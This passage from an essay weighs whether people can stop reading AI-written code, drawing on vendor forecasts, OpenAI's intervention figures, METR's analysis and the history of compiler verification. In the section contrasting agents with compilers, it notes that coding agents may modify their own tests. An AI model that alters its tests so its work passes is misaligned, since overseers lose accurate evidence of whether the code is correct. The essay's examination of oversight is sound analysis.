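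In terms of the formula, Loker expects *h* to fall while *p* stays high, so many defects would escape unless *a* rises a great deal. That forecast is also the argument for buying his company's product. Early evidence doesn't support his predicted date. In the LeadDev survey that CodeRabbit sponsored, published six months later, 82% of respondents still reported manual review of most or all AI-generated code, though much of that review was shallow.

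Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, also expects line-by-line review to disappear but gives no date. He has built a tool that blocks common faults in AI-written code, so he too has an interest, but he admits that "It isn't safe to stop reading code." He has stopped anyway, accepting a little more downtime in return for speed, though he still writes the requirements and tries out the finished program. His example is a service that reports live American football scores, where a wrong score, unlike an overtime error, does little harm and can be spotted by anyone watching the match.

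OpenAI's target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI sells coding agents and has reason to sound confident, but its September report also shows that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

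That figure covers only successful tasks. If agents had succeeded at 80% of such tasks (an invented number), they would have finished fewer than 40% of the total without help. Some interventions may have happened because researchers changed their minds, and an AI system judged which tasks had succeeded. The figure is also weak evidence of how often an unassisted success hid a serious defect. Still, OpenAI's researchers repeatedly had to step in, even though they know these agents better than almost any customer does.

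Fewer human interventions wouldn't reduce the work proportionally. METR expects an agent that needs half as many interventions to fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention would take longer. Even if OpenAI meets its target, it plans to have the automated researcher work under human supervision.

Longer-range forecasts are even less reliable. METR notes that in the model published by AI Futures, a forecasting group, a single assumption about how growth in time horizons accelerates can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. A range that wide can help a company decide whether to keep training junior reviewers, since training takes years and the company may need them. But it doesn't help the company decide when to stop reading code, because that depends on samples of its own code.

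### The compiler precedent

Programmers have already stopped almost entirely reading one kind of code, the machine instructions that compilers produce. After IBM released FORTRAN in 1957, automatic translation replaced much hand-written machine code. Ferris and Bonilla list the other kinds of assurance that developed as checking every instruction became impractical.

| Year | Development | What it offered |
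|---|---|---|
| 1967 | John McCarthy and James Painter's proof | Certainty about a very small compiler, for arithmetic expressions |
| 1973 | FORTRAN test programs from the US National Bureau of Standards | A common test of whether a compiler follows the language's rules |
| 1998 | Translation validation | A check of each translation against its source, without having to trust the compiler |
| 2009 | Leroy's verified compiler | A proof covering a realistic compiler |
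| 2011 | Large-scale random testing of C compilers | Bugs exposed when several compilers disagree about the same program |

The compiler precedent supports the view that people can stop reading the code. It also counts against the idea that proof must come first, because programmers relied on compilers for decades before anyone had verified a realistic one. Programmers probably trusted compilers because so many people used them. Thousands of programs passed through the same compiler, which exposed its faults, and each correction helped every user.

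Coding agents differ from compilers in ways that weaken each of these supports. Ferris and Bonilla point out that agents have to infer what an incomplete request means, act in environments that change as they work, and may modify their own tests. Many agents are also proprietary and difficult to inspect. A compiler treats the same source code the same way every time, so its record on past programs is evidence of how it will handle new ones. An agent's record is weaker evidence, because its next change may require a judgement that none of its earlier changes did.

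Programmers who stopped reading machine code still read source code, which is exact. If nobody reads what an agent writes, the most exact description left may be a request in ordinary English, which might not specify whether a night worker's overtime starts again at midnight. Two agents could then calculate the overtime differently while both following the request, and someone who has read the workers' contract would have to decide between them, whereas the rules of the language usually settle which of two compilers is wrong about a program. The comparison with compilers is therefore closest for translation jobs such as the port of Bun, and weakest for new features.
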